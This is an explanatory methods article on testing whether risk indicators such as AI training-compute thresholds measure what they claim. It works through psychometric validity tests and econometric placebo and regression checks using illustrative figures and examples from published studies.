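Suppose a regulator wants to use training compute as a screen to decide which models outside experts must test before release. The target sentence might read: "the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people with a science degree who can complete a fixed set of tasks relevant to mass-casualty attacks when they use the model instead of a search engine, counting any tools available within twelve months of release." The expected values below are illustrative guesses. In practice, a panel of experts would need to supply them. The correlations are between ranks because compute varies enormously from model to model.

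| Variable | How to measure it | Expected relation with compute | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for severe harm (the target) | Supervised tests with safeguards off | +0.7 | Below +0.5 |
| Dangerous and harmless models (known groups) | Experts' verdicts on the same tests | Median compute at least 10 times higher for dangerous models | Less than 3 times higher |
| Developer budget | Yearly spending on research and computing | +0.6 | At similar budgets, compute does not predict harm scores |
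| Modality | Text, image, audio or video | Similar compute for text and video models with similar harm scores | Over a quarter of flagged models are image or video generators with negligible harm scores |
| Release date | Month of release | +0.5 | Within the same half-year, compute does not predict harm scores |
| General capability | Average score on many benchmarks | +0.8 | Exceeds the correlation with harm scores by more than 0.2 |
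| Number of users | Monthly users in the first year | +0.2 | Above +0.5 |
| Misses | Tests on a random sample below the line | At most 1 in 20 dangerous models falls below it | More than 1 in 10 |

If compute correlates with harmful capability at 0.7, number of users correlates with harmful capability at about 0.3, and compute is related to number of users only through that capability, the expected correlation between compute and number of users is 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2. A result above 0.5 would suggest that compute reflects commercial success.

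Budget and release date need a different kind of failure condition. Compute will have a sizable correlation with both even if the threshold works well, because money buys compute and computing gets cheaper every year. The test should instead check whether compute still predicts harm among developers with similar budgets, or among models released at about the same time.

General capability is the hardest thing to separate from harmful capability, because a model that is better at chemistry and programming will usually be better at their harmful uses. If compute raises general capability (a correlation of 0.8) and general capability largely determines harmful capability (0.9), compute should correlate with harmful capability at about 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7. A much lower correlation would mean that harmful capability also depends on something a compute threshold does not capture, such as specialized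 training data.

### When people disagree about the target

A failed prediction doesn't always count against the indicator. Freiesleben notes that in some studies language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the leading theory of human abilities predicts that the two rise together. The tests might be poor, or the theory might not apply to machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Dell and Rambachan warn that when the theory is weak, a mismatch may be evidence against the theory instead.

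Users of an indicator may also mean different things by its name. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. They cannot publicly validate the test unless they accept roughly the same theoretical network relating aggressiveness to other traits and to behavior.

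AI regulation has the same problem. In the specification above, the number of users is a rival, because a model's popularity does not change what it can help one attacker do. But the AI Act defines systemic risk partly through a model's reach, so the number of users is part of what its indicator should measure. A correlation between compute and users would therefore count against the compute threshold under the specification above, but for it under the Act's definition.

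One way to tell a bad indicator from a disputed target is to have each side rank the same models by risk, using its own definition, before anyone sees the compute figures. Suppose members of each group agree closely among themselves, but the two groups' rankings correlate at only 0.3, and compute correlates at 0.6 with the first group's ranking and 0.1 with the second's. Compute is then a decent indicator of what the first group means by risk and nearly useless for what the second group means. Averaging the two sets of scores on a common scale would hide this difference, because compute would correlate with the average at about 0.43 and look like a mediocre indicator of one thing. If compute correlated weakly with both rankings, the disagreement over definitions would not explain its poor performance. If members of a group could not agree among themselves, their ranking would be too unreliable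 to test any indicator against.

The choice between two such definitions is political, so the regulator should publish a separate specification for each and ask legislators to choose. If legislators want to cover both risks, the regulator can use two indicators and let either one trigger a closer look, though this will produce more false alarms.

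## Correlation tests from psychometrics

After a specification states which correlations to expect, researchers need to check them against data. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the nomological network was useful in theory but came without a method, and that Campbell and Fiske devised their grid of correlations partly to give researchers one they could use.

### Two targets, two methods

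Every test score depends partly on the test's target, which is what it is meant to measure, and partly on its method. A multiple-choice biology exam measures knowledge of biology, but also skill at multiple-choice exams, such as ruling out implausible answers. A *method effect* is similarity between scores that comes from a shared method rather than a shared target. A single test can't separate the effects of target and method. Separating them requires at least two targets, each measured by two methods.

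Suppose a regulator wants to know how much AI models could help with biological attacks and with cyberattacks. It gives 60 models a set of multiple-choice questions on each subject and a set of practical tasks on each, which experts grade. Every model then has four scores, with these invented correlations:

| | Biology, multiple choice | Cyber, multiple choice | Biology, tasks | Cyber, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
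| Biology, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Cyber, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.85) | | |
| Biology, tasks | 0.55 | 0.45 | (0.85) | |
| Cyber, tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske check such a table in four steps:

1. Scores for the same target by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.55, which is acceptable.
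2. That correlation should be higher than the one between different targets measured by different methods. It is, by 0.55 to 0.45.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different targets measured by the same method. It isn't, because 0.55 is less than 0.75.
4. The targets should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. This step needs at least three targets, since two have only one correlation between them. If the regulator added chemical attacks, and biology and chemistry were the closest pair on the multiple-choice questions, they should also be the closest pair on the tasks.

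The failure at step 3 means that a model's multiple-choice score in biology predicts its multiple-choice score in cyber better than it predicts its performance on biology tasks.

These correlations show how much of the variation in scores comes from the format, if each score is the sum of a target, a format effect and random error that are uncorrelated and have the same weights in all four tests. Two scores for the same target in different formats share only the target, so their correlation, 0.55, is the proportion of variation due to the target. Scores for different targets correlate at 0.75 within a format and 0.45 across formats, so the format accounts for the difference, 0.30. Random error accounts for the remaining 0.15. The two targets themselves correlate at 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

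Biology and cyber skill are therefore closely related here, which makes step 3 hard to pass, since any format share above 0.10 would cause a failure. Campbell and Fiske thought failure at this step was probably typical of research on individual differences, and they considered comparisons across methods, as in step 2, the most generally relevant evidence. The regulator needn't discard its biology tests, but it shouldn't rely on one format. Averaging the two biology scores raises the target's share of the variation from 55% to 71%.

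### Method effects in real data

Method effects can be large. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst, both measured by activity in a running wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as closely as repeated measurements of either drive. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box, where an animal has to cross a barrier, correlated at only 0.48. The wheel seems to have measured a tendency to run in wheels as much as hunger or thirst.

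A study of 57 people shows how relying on a single method can create a false finding. In interviews, attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses correlated at 0.64, which might suggest a general attitude to authority. The researchers also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits, and there the correlation was 0.23. The interview and checklist measures of attitudes toward bosses correlated at −0.10, so the two methods gave inconsistent results even for the same attitude.

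Methods are rarely completely independent. If the same experts wrote the regulator's questions and its tasks from the same textbooks, the correlations across methods would probably rise together. The gap between 0.55 and 0.45 would then be more informative than the 0.55 itself. But with 60 models, a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance, and the original four steps include no test for that.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) add such a test in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They first remove random error from the correlations, then calculate a standard error for each comparison. Their example uses survey answers and test results from 18,047 eighth-grade students, with school subjects in place of methods. Students' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics, but only 0.20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. The difference of 0.31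 had a standard error of 0.012, so chance can't explain it. Across all the traits and subjects, the average margin at step 3 was only 0.04, and for mathematics it was zero.

Marsh and colleagues treat both dimensions of the matrix as equally meaningful, since school subjects, unlike question formats, are not a nuisance. A regulator may sometimes want to do the same, because skill at practical tasks in any subject could itself be a danger worth measuring. If the regulator decides that it is, part of the 0.30 that counted as a format effect becomes something the regulator wants to measure, at least for the task scores.

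### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes scores look less related than the properties behind them, because it adds variation to each score without adding anything that the scores share. If the reliabilities are known, a simple formula corrects for this:

corrected correlation = r_xy ÷ √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between tests *x* and *y*, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, credit the formula to Spearman, who published it in 1904. Suppose that a biology test and a test of general ability correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Then

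0.60 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.80.

After the correction, general ability accounts for about 64% of the variation in what the biology test reliably measures, up from an apparent 36%. A regulator who looked only at the uncorrected correlation of 0.60 might think that the test mostly measured something other than general ability.

Without the correction, a less reliable test looks more distinct. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.40 would correlate at just 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 even if the properties they measure correlated at 0.80. A rule that required a low raw correlation with a rival variable would therefore be easier to pass with a noisier test.

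The formula can also overcorrect. If the regulator underestimated the two reliabilities at 0.60 and 0.55, the corrected correlation would be 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, is too low when some questions reflect the target better than others. The bias is small in an example from Pieters and colleagues, where a true correlation of 0.80 is estimated as 0.81, but a researcher who has only the total scores can't tell how large it is.

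The correction removes only random error. In the matrix above, it raises the correlation between the two biology scores from 0.55 to 0.55 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.65. The remaining disagreement comes from the different formats. The correction raises the correlation between the multiple-choice scores for biology and cyber from 0.75 to 0.75 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.88. This is higher than the correlation of 0.82 between the targets themselves because the shared format still inflates it.

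### Two popular rules that can disagree

Many researchers have only one measurement method. They ask several questions about each of two targets and want to know whether the two sets of questions measure different things. Two common rules are based on the idea that questions about the same target should have more in common with each other than with questions about something else.

Claes Fornell and David Larcker published theirs in 1981. It uses each item's *loading*, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the item and its target. The *average variance extracted* (AVE) is the average of the squared loadings, or the share of a typical item's variation that the target explains. For three items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is

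(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.65.

The Fornell-Larcker criterion requires each test's average variance extracted (AVE) to exceed the square of the correlation between the two tests' targets, after that correlation is corrected for random error. A test with an AVE of 0.65 can pass only if the corrected correlation is below √0.65 ≈ 0.81.

The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT), introduced in 2015, compares average correlations between items:

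HTMT = average across targets ÷ √(average within target 1 × average within target 2)

If items about different targets correlate at 0.60 on average, and items about the same target at 0.70 and 0.65, then

HTMT = 0.60 ÷ √(0.70 × 0.65) ≈ 0.89.

The result estimates the correlation between the two targets. The usual cut-offs are 0.85 and 0.90, so this pair would fail under the first and pass under the second. Neither number follows from any theory. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) reports that the ratio's inventors took both from earlier literature. Voorhees and colleagues later recommended 0.85 based on a simulation, but they had decided beforehand that a true correlation of 0.75 was acceptable and one of 0.90 was not. Pieters and colleagues point out that this decision determined the result.

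The same pair fails the Fornell-Larcker criterion. If all the items on each test are equally good, the AVEs equal the average correlations within each target, 0.70 and 0.65, and both are below the squared correlation between the targets, 0.89² ≈ 0.79.

The rules can also give opposite results. In an example from Rönkkö and Cho, all the items have loadings of 0.72 and the targets correlate at 0.75. The pair fails the Fornell-Larcker criterion but is well inside both HTMT cut-offs. When the loadings are 0.92 and the targets correlate at 0.91, the pair passes Fornell-Larcker but fails both HTMT cut-offs. When all loadings are equal, the Fornell-Larcker limit on the correlation equals the loading, so it is stricter for noisier items. The HTMT cut-offs do not depend on item quality.

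Rönkkö and Cho criticize both rules. They consider Fornell-Larcker severely biased because it compares a correlation corrected for error with the average reliability of a single item, which is not corrected. In practice it rarely detects a problem, because researchers commonly misapply it by using the raw correlation between total scores. Suppose the tests in the HTMT example have three items each. Their total scores correlate at 0.77, and 0.77² ≈ 0.59 is below both AVEs, so a pair that should fail passes.

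Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT is algebraically the same as the old correction for unreliability, with one version of Cronbach's alpha as the reliability. HTMT involves only one method, so it can't detect a method effect, even though its name suggests a connection with the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Pieters and colleagues also say that researchers should stop using Fornell-Larcker. They reviewed 79 marketing articles on new questionnaires and found that 43 used it, all without a statistical test. One test failed although its target correlated at only 0.47 with the other test's target, because its AVE of 0.09 allowed a correlation of at most √0.09 = 0.30. They propose replacing the AVE with the reliability of the whole test, so that a test with a reliability of 0.81 would allow a correlation of up to √0.81 = 0.90.

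This method suits short questionnaires better than AI benchmarks. Reliability rises with the number of items, so a benchmark with hundreds of questions can have a reliability close to 1 and would pass in almost any comparison. A regulator using long tests would still need to choose a lower limit.

### One trait or two

A *factor model* describes each item's score as a loading multiplied by an unobserved trait, plus error. To test whether biology and cyber tasks measure one trait or two, a researcher fits a model with two correlated traits, then fits the same model with the correlation fixed at 1, which effectively makes them one trait. The second model can never fit better, so the researcher checks how much worse it fits, usually with a misfit statistic called chi-square. If the true correlation is 1, fixing it there raises chi-square by more than 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

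Suppose the two-trait model estimates the correlation at 0.86 and has a chi-square of 41.0. With the correlation fixed at 1, chi-square rises to 61.0, so two traits fit clearly better. However, Rönkkö and Cho note that with enough data even a correlation of 0.98 will differ significantly from 1, although two traits that close are hard to interpret as separate. They recommend fixing the correlation at a lower limit, such as 0.9. If chi-square then rises only from 41.0 to 42.8, the data are compatible with a correlation of 0.9, and the regulator can't claim that the tasks measure clearly different abilities.

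Rönkkö and Cho compared factor models with the simpler methods on more than a million simulated datasets. When all the items had equal loadings, the results were nearly identical. When the loadings were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average estimate of a true correlation of 0.80 was 0.88 with HTMT and 0.80 with the factor model.

Factor models can also give wrong estimates if the researcher specifies the structure incorrectly. For example, writing code to analyze a virus genome draws on both cyber and biology skill. In the simulations, when a third of one test's items drew on both traits and the model didn't account for this, the estimated correlation was 0.82 instead of the true 0.70. With two-thirds of the items affected, the estimate rose to 0.89. Including the overlap in the model brought the estimates back to about 0.70 but made them less precise.

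Marsh and colleagues warn that a single model with one factor for each target and one for each method often fails to produce a usable answer, even on data simulated to match it. They therefore went back to the matrix and improved it.

*Item response models* do a similar job for questions with right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

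1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two points higher has an 88% chance. To test for a second trait, the researcher replaces *aθ* with *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ and checks whether the new version predicts the answers enough better to justify its extra parameters. Both versions estimate the difficulty of each question separately, so two tests don't look like measures of different abilities just because one is harder.

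A single trait may fit the data best only because of which models are in the sample. Rönkkö and Cho imagine a study of hair color and gender that includes only blond men and dark-haired women. No statistical method could separate the two variables in that sample, although they are nearly unrelated in the population. Similarly, if every AI model in a test had learned from similar data, biology and cyber skill would rise together. The remedy is to add models that are strong in one area and weak in the other.

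### How close is too close

Rönkkö and Cho found that organizational researchers used "discriminant validity" in different senses, often without defining it. Some meant that a measure captures only its target, while others meant that two targets can be distinguished empirically. No article in their review of three journals from 2013 to 2016 treated discriminant validity as a matter of degree.

Under one proposed definition, two measures of supposedly distinct properties have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct things. Discriminant validity is then a feature of a pair of measures, so better measurement can improve it. The definition doesn't specify how low the correlation must be. Its proponents found that, in practice, researchers nearly always treated corrected correlations above 0.9 as a problem,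 seldom worried about those below 0.8, and disagreed about those in between.

Rönkkö and Cho turned this practice into four grades, based on the upper end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval:

| Upper end of the interval | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No evidence of a problem |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to just under 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

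Using the upper end of the interval puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the measures differ. An estimate of 0.75 with an interval from 0.58 to 0.92 would count as a moderate problem, even though the estimate alone looks safe. With more data, the interval might narrow to between 0.71 and 0.79, which would no longer count as a problem. Under a rule based only on the estimate, a developer could pass by luck in a small sample.

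Pieters and colleagues object that all fixed limits below 1 are arbitrary and that researchers can pick whichever suits their results. Rönkkö and Cho agree that simulations can't supply the right limit and that each field has to reach a consensus. If a regulator fixes its limit in the specification, it at least can't pick one later to suit the results.

No correlation cutoff can replace thinking about what the tests are meant to measure. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity may correlate above 0.99, yet they are different things with different causes and consequences. They also imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Each shows zero outside its range, so their readings correlate at only about 0.45 although both measure temperature. Similarly, two biology tests for AI models will correlate poorly, even if they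 measure a single skill, when strong models all get full marks on the easy test and weak models all get zero on the hard one.

When a correlation is too high, Rönkkö and Cho advise checking first whether the two targets are really one idea under two names. If they are not, the next step is to check the statistical model, which may not account for items that draw on both. The researcher should collect different data only after these checks.

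### Does a score mean the same thing in every group

Even a good measure can mean different things for different kinds of model. Suppose that a regulator gives the same biology tasks to text models, which answer in ordinary language, and to biology models, which learned from DNA and protein sequences. Capability *c* is the target, and the average scores turn out to be

text models: score = 20 + 10*c*

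biology models: score = 35 + 10*c*

Many of the tasks involve sequences, so biology models get 15 extra points at any level of capability. A score of 60 therefore corresponds to a capability of 4 for a text model but only 2.5 for a biology model. A single threshold of 60 would cover biology models that are much less capable than some of the text models it leaves out.

*Measurement invariance* means that scores relate to the target in the same way in every group. Researchers test it by fitting a factor model to all the groups and adding restrictions one at a time:

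- *Configural* invariance requires the same items to go with the same traits in every group.
- *Weak* invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a rise in capability raises the scores equally. In the example, both groups gain 10 points for each unit.
- *Strong* invariance adds equal starting points. The example fails here, because 20 and 35 differ.
- *Strict* invariance adds equal amounts of random error.

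If the fit becomes much worse at some stage, the groups differ in that respect. Comparing two groups' average capability requires strong invariance, but weak invariance is enough for comparing how capability relates to something else, such as compute, within each group.

Marsh and colleagues ran this sequence on their sample of students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The fit barely changed from one stage to the next, so they analyzed the four groups together.

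The method needs some items that work equally well in both groups, to fix a common scale. If every task favored biology models by 15 points, that advantage would be statistically indistinguishable from greater capability. A regulator would need outside evidence, such as trials of how much each kind of model helps people, to choose a few neutral tasks.

### Choosing a test

| Data | Suitable test | Main limitation |
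|---|---|---|
| Several targets, each measured by several methods | Multitrait-multimethod matrix | The methods may be less independent than they look |
| One total score or figure for each property, with known reliabilities | Correction for unreliability | Method effects remain |
| Correlations between the items of two tests | HTMT, as a quick check | Misleading when items differ in quality |
| Graded items for each target, from many models | Factor model, with a confidence interval for the correlation | Misleading if the model leaves out items that draw on both targets |
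| Right and wrong answers to individual questions | Item response model with one trait, then two | Needs many questions and many models |
| The same items given to different kinds of model | Measurement invariance | Needs neutral items and enough models of each kind |

The table omits Fornell-Larcker because the factor model that supplies its inputs also gives the correlation directly. Training compute is a single figure per AI model, so the correction for unreliability is the natural choice. To estimate the reliability, two teams can independently estimate compute for the same AI models.

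Factor models, item response models, the Fornell-Larcker criterion, HTMT and the usual invariance tests all assume a reflective indicator. They don't apply to the components of a formative indicator, such as a severe-harm score, but a regulator can still use them within one component, such as the biology tasks. The regulator can also put the total score into a multitrait-multimethod matrix or correct it for unreliability, provided that the regulator estimates reliability by repeating the whole measurement rather than from agreement among the components.

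## Regression and placebo tests from econometrics

Compute, budget and harmful capability tend to rise together, so correlations alone can't show whether compute tracks capability or only budget. Economists and epidemiologists often face this problem because they can rarely run experiments, and several of their tests for it suit risk indicators.

### What the indicator adds once the rival is known

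An indicator has *incremental validity* if it helps to predict the target among cases with the same value of the rival. The simplest measure is the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation left between two variables after subtracting from each whatever a third variable predicts:

partial correlation = (r_IT − r_IR × r_RT) ÷ √((1 − r_IR²) × (1 − r_RT²))

Here *I* is the indicator, *T* the target and *R* the rival. Suppose that compute correlates at 0.70 with harm-test scores and at 0.85 with budget, and that budget correlates at 0.80 with harm-test scores. If compute tracked budget and nothing else that matters, it would still correlate with harm scores at 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The actual figure is only 0.02 higher, so

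(0.70 − 0.68) ÷ √((1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.06.

Among developers with similar budgets, compute would be almost useless for predicting harm scores. With 60 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.31, so compute could still make a modest contribution. A regulator who couldn't see developers' budgets might still keep using compute as a screen.

The test assumes that the indicator does not affect the target through the rival. Compute probably increases harmful capability mainly by increasing general capability, so holding general capability fixed could make a sound indicator fail. Budget is a fairer rival to hold fixed because developers have the money before they buy the compute.

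The test also assumes an accurate measure of the rival. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. The partial correlation was now 0.33 and statistically significant, because ice cream sales still carried information about temperature that the ratings missed. The false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

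The compute example is just as fragile. If the budget figures had a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually find acceptable, the partial correlation would be 0.34 instead of 0.06. At 0.6 it would be 0.49, and compute would look like a strong independent predictor. Outsiders' guesses at a private company's budget could easily be that unreliable.

More data makes this error more likely. For a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a rate of 25% in a study of 30,000 people with weak correlations of 0.2 and reliabilities of 0.8. With reliabilities of 0.4, the rate is 76%. A larger sample shrinks the random error but not the part of the rival that the control missed, so the test becomes more likely to detect that part.

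Researchers also use regression to argue that two measures are distinct because each predicts an outcome after controlling for the other. Two noisy measures of the same thing will do this too, because together they are more accurate than either is alone. Westfall and Yarkoni tested this with data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires have scales meant to measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two scales for a trait often appeared to predict behavior independently. This almost never happened in structural equation models, which allow for measurement error.

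These models in effect correct for unreliability within the regression. A researcher with only one measure of the rival can assume a range of reliabilities and check whether the conclusion holds across that range. A regulator might use such a model to check whether a safety benchmark still predicts incidents after release, after accounting for general capability, but would need data on many AI models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with about 20 AI models, a partial correlation must reach about 0.62 for its test to detect it reliably.

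### Looking for a relation where there should be none

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment without its active ingredient. If the effect still appears, something else is causing it. A *negative control* applies the same idea where experiments aren't possible. It is an outcome or exposure that should be unrelated to the indicator if the indicator measures what it is meant to measure. Economists usually call checking for such a relation a *placebo test*.

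The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues popularized the term in their field in 2010. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the two conditions that Lipsitch's group set for a negative-control outcome. The exposure under study must not affect it, and it must be open to the same biases as the real outcome.

For example, older people vaccinated against flu go to hospital less often during the flu season, but the vaccine may not be the reason. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that found virtually the same difference before the season began, when there was little flu to prevent. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated.

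For the small-print reading test, a negative control could be how well each child catches a ball, which depends on eyesight but not on reading skill. If eyesight and catching correlate at 0.6, scores on the small-print test, which correlate with eyesight at 0.9, will correlate with catching at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But even a perfect reading test would correlate with catching at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because reading skill and eyesight correlate at 0.5. The school should expect a correlation of zero from a perfect test only when the target and the rival are unrelated. Otherwise it has to calculate the expected correlation in advance and check whether the observed one is clearly higher.

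Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, avoids choosing such a figure by comparing outcomes with each other. Her test is for algorithms that predict a yes-or-no outcome, when the true target is unobservable but acceptable stand-ins exist. In college admissions, for example, the target is whether an applicant would thrive, acceptable stand-ins include grades and later employment, and the forbidden outcomes are race and gender. Coston adjusts the algorithm's predictions to fit each outcome, then compares the average errors. The algorithm passes only if its errors are significantly larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one.

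In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. She treats a failure as inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. A pass can also make the algorithm look better than it is, because a poorly recorded forbidden outcome is harder to predict whatever the algorithm does.

The weakest point of any negative control is the untestable assumption that it shares the biases of the real comparison. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why they made this assumption. A reassuring result may also come from too little data, or from two biases that cancel out. *Negative controls* points out that an alarming result may come from missing data or measurement error rather than from the rival explanation the researcher suspected. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which results will count as null.

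To test a compute threshold, a regulator could check whether the compute used to train a developer's next model predicts the harm score of its current one, holding the current model's compute fixed. The later training run can't have affected the earlier model, so a relation would suggest that compute partly tracks something lasting about the developer, such as its wealth or staff.

### Events that move one variable and not the other

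Sometimes an event changes the target while leaving the rival alone, or the reverse. A sound indicator should follow the target in both cases.

| Event | Reading skill | Eyesight | Sound reading test | Small-print test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school hands out glasses | Same at first | Better | No change | Scores jump |
| The school adds six weeks of reading lessons | Better | Same | Scores rise | Little change |

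The school needs both kinds of event. Shoe size would pass the glasses test, because glasses don't affect it, but it would also stay the same after the reading lessons.

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of the event from other changes at the time. Suppose half of the classes get glasses and their average score on the small-print test rises from 50 to 62, while the average in the other classes rises from 50 to 53. The glasses then account for 12 − 3 = 9 points. If scores for reading aloud from a large-print book rose equally in both groups, those 9 points reflect eyesight and not reading.

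That calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Economists often check this assumption by looking for an "effect" before the event, as Coston notes. If the classes with glasses were already improving faster a term earlier, the event can't explain the whole difference.

Timing also matters after the event. Children who can now see the page will read more, and a year later many of them will read better. A test that still showed no improvement by then would be faulty. Other events change more than one thing from the start. A developer that receives a large investment can buy more chips and hire better researchers in the same month, which changes both its budget and its models' capabilities.

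For AI, a useful event would be a developer removing dangerous biology material from the training data of an otherwise unchanged model. If the model's harmful capability fell while its compute count stayed the same, the regulator would have found a difference in risk that its compute threshold can't detect.

### Several proxies that should give the same answer

An *overidentification test* compares estimates of the same quantity from several proxies. It comes from *instrumental variables*, a method economists use when they can't measure a cause accurately or can't separate it from other causes. An instrument is a variable that correlates with the cause and is connected with the outcome only through that cause.

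Suppose that a school wants to know how many marks in history an extra point of reading skill is worth. Its read-aloud scores contain random error, so an ordinary regression would give too low a figure. A second measure of reading can serve as an instrument:

estimate = covariance of instrument with history marks ÷ covariance of instrument with read-aloud scores

With teachers' ratings of reading as the instrument, the estimate is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 marks. With a handwritten comprehension test, it is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. If both instruments were valid, the two estimates would differ only by chance. Here they differ because neat handwriting, which has nothing to do with reading skill, earns marks in both the comprehension test and the history exam.

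Denis Sargan published a formal test in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen extended it to a wider class of models in 1982. With two instruments and one unknown effect, the statistic is roughly the squared difference between the two estimates, measured in standard errors. If the difference of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.10, the statistic is 2.5² = 6.25, which exceeds the usual 5% limit of 3.84, so the test rejects the claim that both instruments are valid. The limit rises with more instruments; according to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025), it depends on the number of instruments minus the number of unknown effects. A single instrument can't be tested this way because there is no second estimate to compare.

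Proxies that share a flaw can all pass the test, so passing is weaker evidence than it seems. If the school had used two handwritten tests, both would have given about 0.75, and the statistic would have been close to zero. In simulations reported in *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (2024), Sargan's test often failed to reject instruments that violated the assumptions.

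A rejection indicates that at least one instrument is invalid but not which one, as *Optimal Instrument Selection using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018) explains. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) adds that the rejection may instead come from a different mistake, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relation. The test can also reject valid instruments if they are weak, meaning that they barely correlate with the cause. The school would then be dividing by a number close to zero, so small chance variations in the data would change its estimates greatly. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) finds that the usual test rejects too often when instruments are weak.

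A regulator could use expert-graded tasks, red-team findings and trials with novices as three proxies for harmful capability, estimate with each how much that capability raises the number of misuse reports, and investigate any differences between the estimates.

### The dispute over teachers' scores

Economists have argued for years over whether a teacher's *value-added* score passes a placebo test. Many US proposals to reward good teachers and dismiss bad ones depend on these scores. A typical model predicts each pupil's test result from the previous year's result and factors such as disability and family poverty. The teacher's score is the average difference between their pupils' actual and predicted results. It is meant to measure the teacher's effect on learning, and the main rival explanation for a high or low score is the kind of pupil the teacher gets. The Regulatory Review's *The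 Hidden Governance in AI* raises this worry about EVAAS, a commercial value-added tool that gives systematically lower scores in under-resourced districts.

The economist Jesse Rothstein devised a placebo test in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. Yet in data from North Carolina, three widely used value-added models showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Schools were evidently not assigning pupils to teachers at random, even among pupils whom the models treated as alike. Rothstein concluded that policies based on these models would reward and punish the wrong teachers.

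Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, showed that a sound model can fail this test. If a school puts pupils with strong fourth-grade results in Ms. Lee's fifth-grade class, being in her class will "predict" their fourth-grade gains. But a model that adjusts for fourth-grade results when it scores her teaching may already have removed the bias from this sorting. In their view, the test shows that schools sort pupils, which could bias the scores but need not.

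*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2017) describes the next step, an event-based test from their 2014 study of New York City records. When a teacher with a high score leaves a school's fourth grade, the next group of fourth-graders should do worse by the amount that the scores predict. The researchers calculated each teacher's score from other years, so that the same results would not appear on both sides of the comparison. If the scores were accurate on average, a predicted change of one point would go with an actual change of one point. The actual change was 0.96 points for each predicted point, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

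Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis in North Carolina, in a comment whose main title is also *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, and got 1.03. He then ran a placebo test, replacing pupils' current results with those from the year before they met the teachers. The figure should have been zero, but it was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021. Chetty and his coauthors confirmed the pattern in New York, and other researchers found it in Los Angeles. When Rothstein controlled for the change in how well prepared the pupils were, the main figure fell from 1.03 to 0.89.

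He traced much of the failure to missing data. The original study had left out classes whose teachers had taught too briefly to have a value-added score, and these teachers were not a random selection. In New York they made up 16% of the teacher observations.

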